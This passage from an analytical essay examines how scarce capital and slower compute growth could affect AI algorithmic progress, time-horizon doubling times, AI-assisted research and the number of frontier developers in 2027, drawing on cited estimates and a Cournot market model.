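The rule is strict because the theory assumes that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes the possibility of AI speeding up its own development through software alone. When they added human researchers as a second input and assumed that their number kept growing, halving compute growth cut progress by about 45% instead of 50%. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend only somewhat, because developers would invest more in algorithms.

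The effect of scarce capital depends heavily on whether algorithms can improve without more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares three estimates of how quickly algorithms have been improving, all around three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs about a third or a quarter as much compute as the year before to train an equally capable model. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency grows 3.5-fold, together they have the effect of 14 times as much compute. If compute only doubles, efficiency has to grow sevenfold to have the same effect.

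The table applies the first equation to several cases. For comparison, the time horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows fourfold and efficiency 3.5-fold.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Doubling time if compute doubles each year | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 14 months | Ever longer |
| 3.5-fold a year, as before | 9 months | 15 months |
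| 7-fold a year | 7 months | 9 months |
| 12-fold a year | 6 months | 7 months |

To find where past gains came from, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below the usual estimates.

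The small scale may explain some of the difference. Patel and Han think the new designs mattered mainly because they let developers use far more compute without training breaking down. That kind of improvement does little for a developer whose compute has stopped growing. Better data could still help. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could find better data by training models on different data and comparing the results.

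Some algorithms also save more compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in small runs and fourfold in runs 100,000 times larger. Past growth in compute has therefore made algorithmic progress look faster than it would be with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson thinks the effect is small because developers probably measure their gains every few months, before compute has grown much. In another of his examples, a gain of about threefold shrinks to 2.5-fold when compute stays fixed. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the 15 months in the table would become 20.

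### Whether AI research could make up the loss

Algorithms would have to improve faster than before to make up for the missing compute, and AI that helps with research might make that possible. OpenAI's training records seem at first to support this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

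But OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, so the faster improvement did not happen during a funding squeeze. It can also be explained without AIs doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used compute that had been available for larger runs. If so, the jump was mostly a one-time catch-up, and a developer without spare compute couldn't repeat it.

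The loss figures also leave out much of what makes models better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models improved greatly over that time, mainly through later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shares Anthropic's loss curve and notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

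According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), which discusses METR's report on Anthropic, progress at the company became about twice as fast while growth in training compute did not speed up. METR guesses that AI was the main cause. Doubling the pace of progress would more than make up for compute growth falling by half. Davidson takes the speed-up as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research work barely helps unless compute also grows faster, but still finds it plausible that a lack of compute would limit the speed-up later.

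AI may also account for less of the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's later doubling looks similar and could have the same cause. Epoch AI also found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, when AI agents could do little research.

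A developer with too few chips has to choose which experiments are worth running, and AI is currently better at helping researchers run experiments than at choosing them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents help its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress from speeding up as much. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

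AI-assisted research could plausibly offset a mild slowdown in compute growth. If compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 4.7-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold to keep the same overall pace. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would have to grow 14-fold a year with no extra chips for experiments, which no developer has shown it can do.

### Why scarce capital favors a few large companies

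A slowdown would affect some developers more than others, because a model costs the same to develop however many customers it attracts. In the 2023 paper *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models therefore tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among less capable models. *Concentrating Intelligence*, their 2024 paper, described competition among the leading developers as fierce but warned of a risk that the market would become more concentrated.

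Cournot's model, introduced earlier, can show how many developers a market can support. The table uses the same demand and costs, scaled up so that a single seller would earn $160 billion a year before paying for development.

| Equal developers | Each one's annual profit before development |
|---|---|
| 1 | $160 billion |
| 2 | $71 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion |
| 4 | $26 billion |
| 5 | $18 billion |

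The market can support four developers if staying at the frontier costs each of them $20 billion a year, but only two if it costs $50 billion. More can stay in business as long as investors cover their losses, which helps explain why a monopoly hasn't appeared. Big Technology suggested in July 2026 that there might be five, six or seven leading developers, and described the efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX as "profit-insensitive".

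Google and Meta can use advertising profits to pay for models that lose money, but they also need capital for their data centers. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at the same pace. If lenders withdrew, these companies could build less and still pay their researchers, whereas a developer without other profits might have to cut research as well as construction.

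A company that owns its data centers can also run experiments with less cash. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, a developer that rents it pays $3 for each hour of experiments. An owner that has already paid for the chip spends only $1, although it gives up the rent that someone else might have paid. If rents fall because other developers are cutting back, the owner gives up less by using the chip itself.

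Governments could keep a developer in business through subsidies, cheap electricity or large contracts. An extra $1 billion a year would cover only 2% of OpenAI's estimated development budget. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent $312 million in total in the first half of 2025, so $1 billion would have covered more than a year and a half of its spending at that rate. State support is therefore more likely to keep a smaller national developer in business than to replace investors at the frontier. A government that values a domestic supplier for security reasons may keep paying even if the developer never makes a profit.

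### What keeps smaller developers close

Matching an existing model is much cheaper than building the first one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate is based on the models that used the least compute to reach each level and depends partly on subjective weights. If compute prices stay the same, a follower could match a $1 billion training run a year later for $17 million to $63 million, plus the cost of research and staff. At the more usual estimate of 3.5-fold a year, the run would cost about $290 million.

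Big Technology credits Chinese developers with catching up with American developers despite having less advanced computing infrastructure. Moonshot's best open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026. Scarce capital could narrow the gap further by slowing the leaders. But many followers also need investors, and none can copy a frontier model before someone has paid to develop it.

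Open-weight models therefore spread the use of AI more reliably than they spread frontier development. A shortage of capital could leave two or three companies training the best models while dozens sell slightly older ones at low prices. Most private users would find it hard to distinguish this from a competitive market.

### Fewer developers or slower progress in 2027

A capital shortage in 2027 would probably reduce the number of frontier developers before it slowed all of them. Data centers already under construction would keep adding compute during the year, and developers differ greatly in how much outside money they need. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. Anthropic has roughly $250 billion after its stock market listing, and Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. OpenAI could cut its research budget to survive, but it could then fall behind the frontier.

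If one developer cuts back, its rivals might even speed up for a while, because they can use the chips it leaves idle. Suppose five developers have equal amounts of compute and two stop training frontier models. If the other three rent equal shares of the idle chips, each has two-thirds more compute, which is as much as it would gain in four to five months if its compute were growing fourfold a year. Compute already moves between developers in this way. Epoch AI's data on large data centers lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

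The outcome depends most on who loses access to money. If investors stopped funding only the developers that lose money, the number of developers would fall, but the rest could continue at nearly the same pace. If lenders also stopped buying the large cloud companies' bonds, data center construction would slow for everyone. The effect on new models would be strongest from 2028, when the unbuilt data centers would have opened.

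Suppliers could also prevent a developer from dropping out. Microsoft, for example, might accept lower rent from OpenAI rather than lose a large customer and the value of its stake. That would keep one more developer at the frontier but leave Microsoft with less money for its own data centers.

Having fewer developers could eventually slow progress too. If only two or three remained, each could sell its current model for longer before a competitor overtook it, so it would have less reason to spend $50 billion on the next one. Cheap open-weight models from trailing developers would limit how long each could wait.
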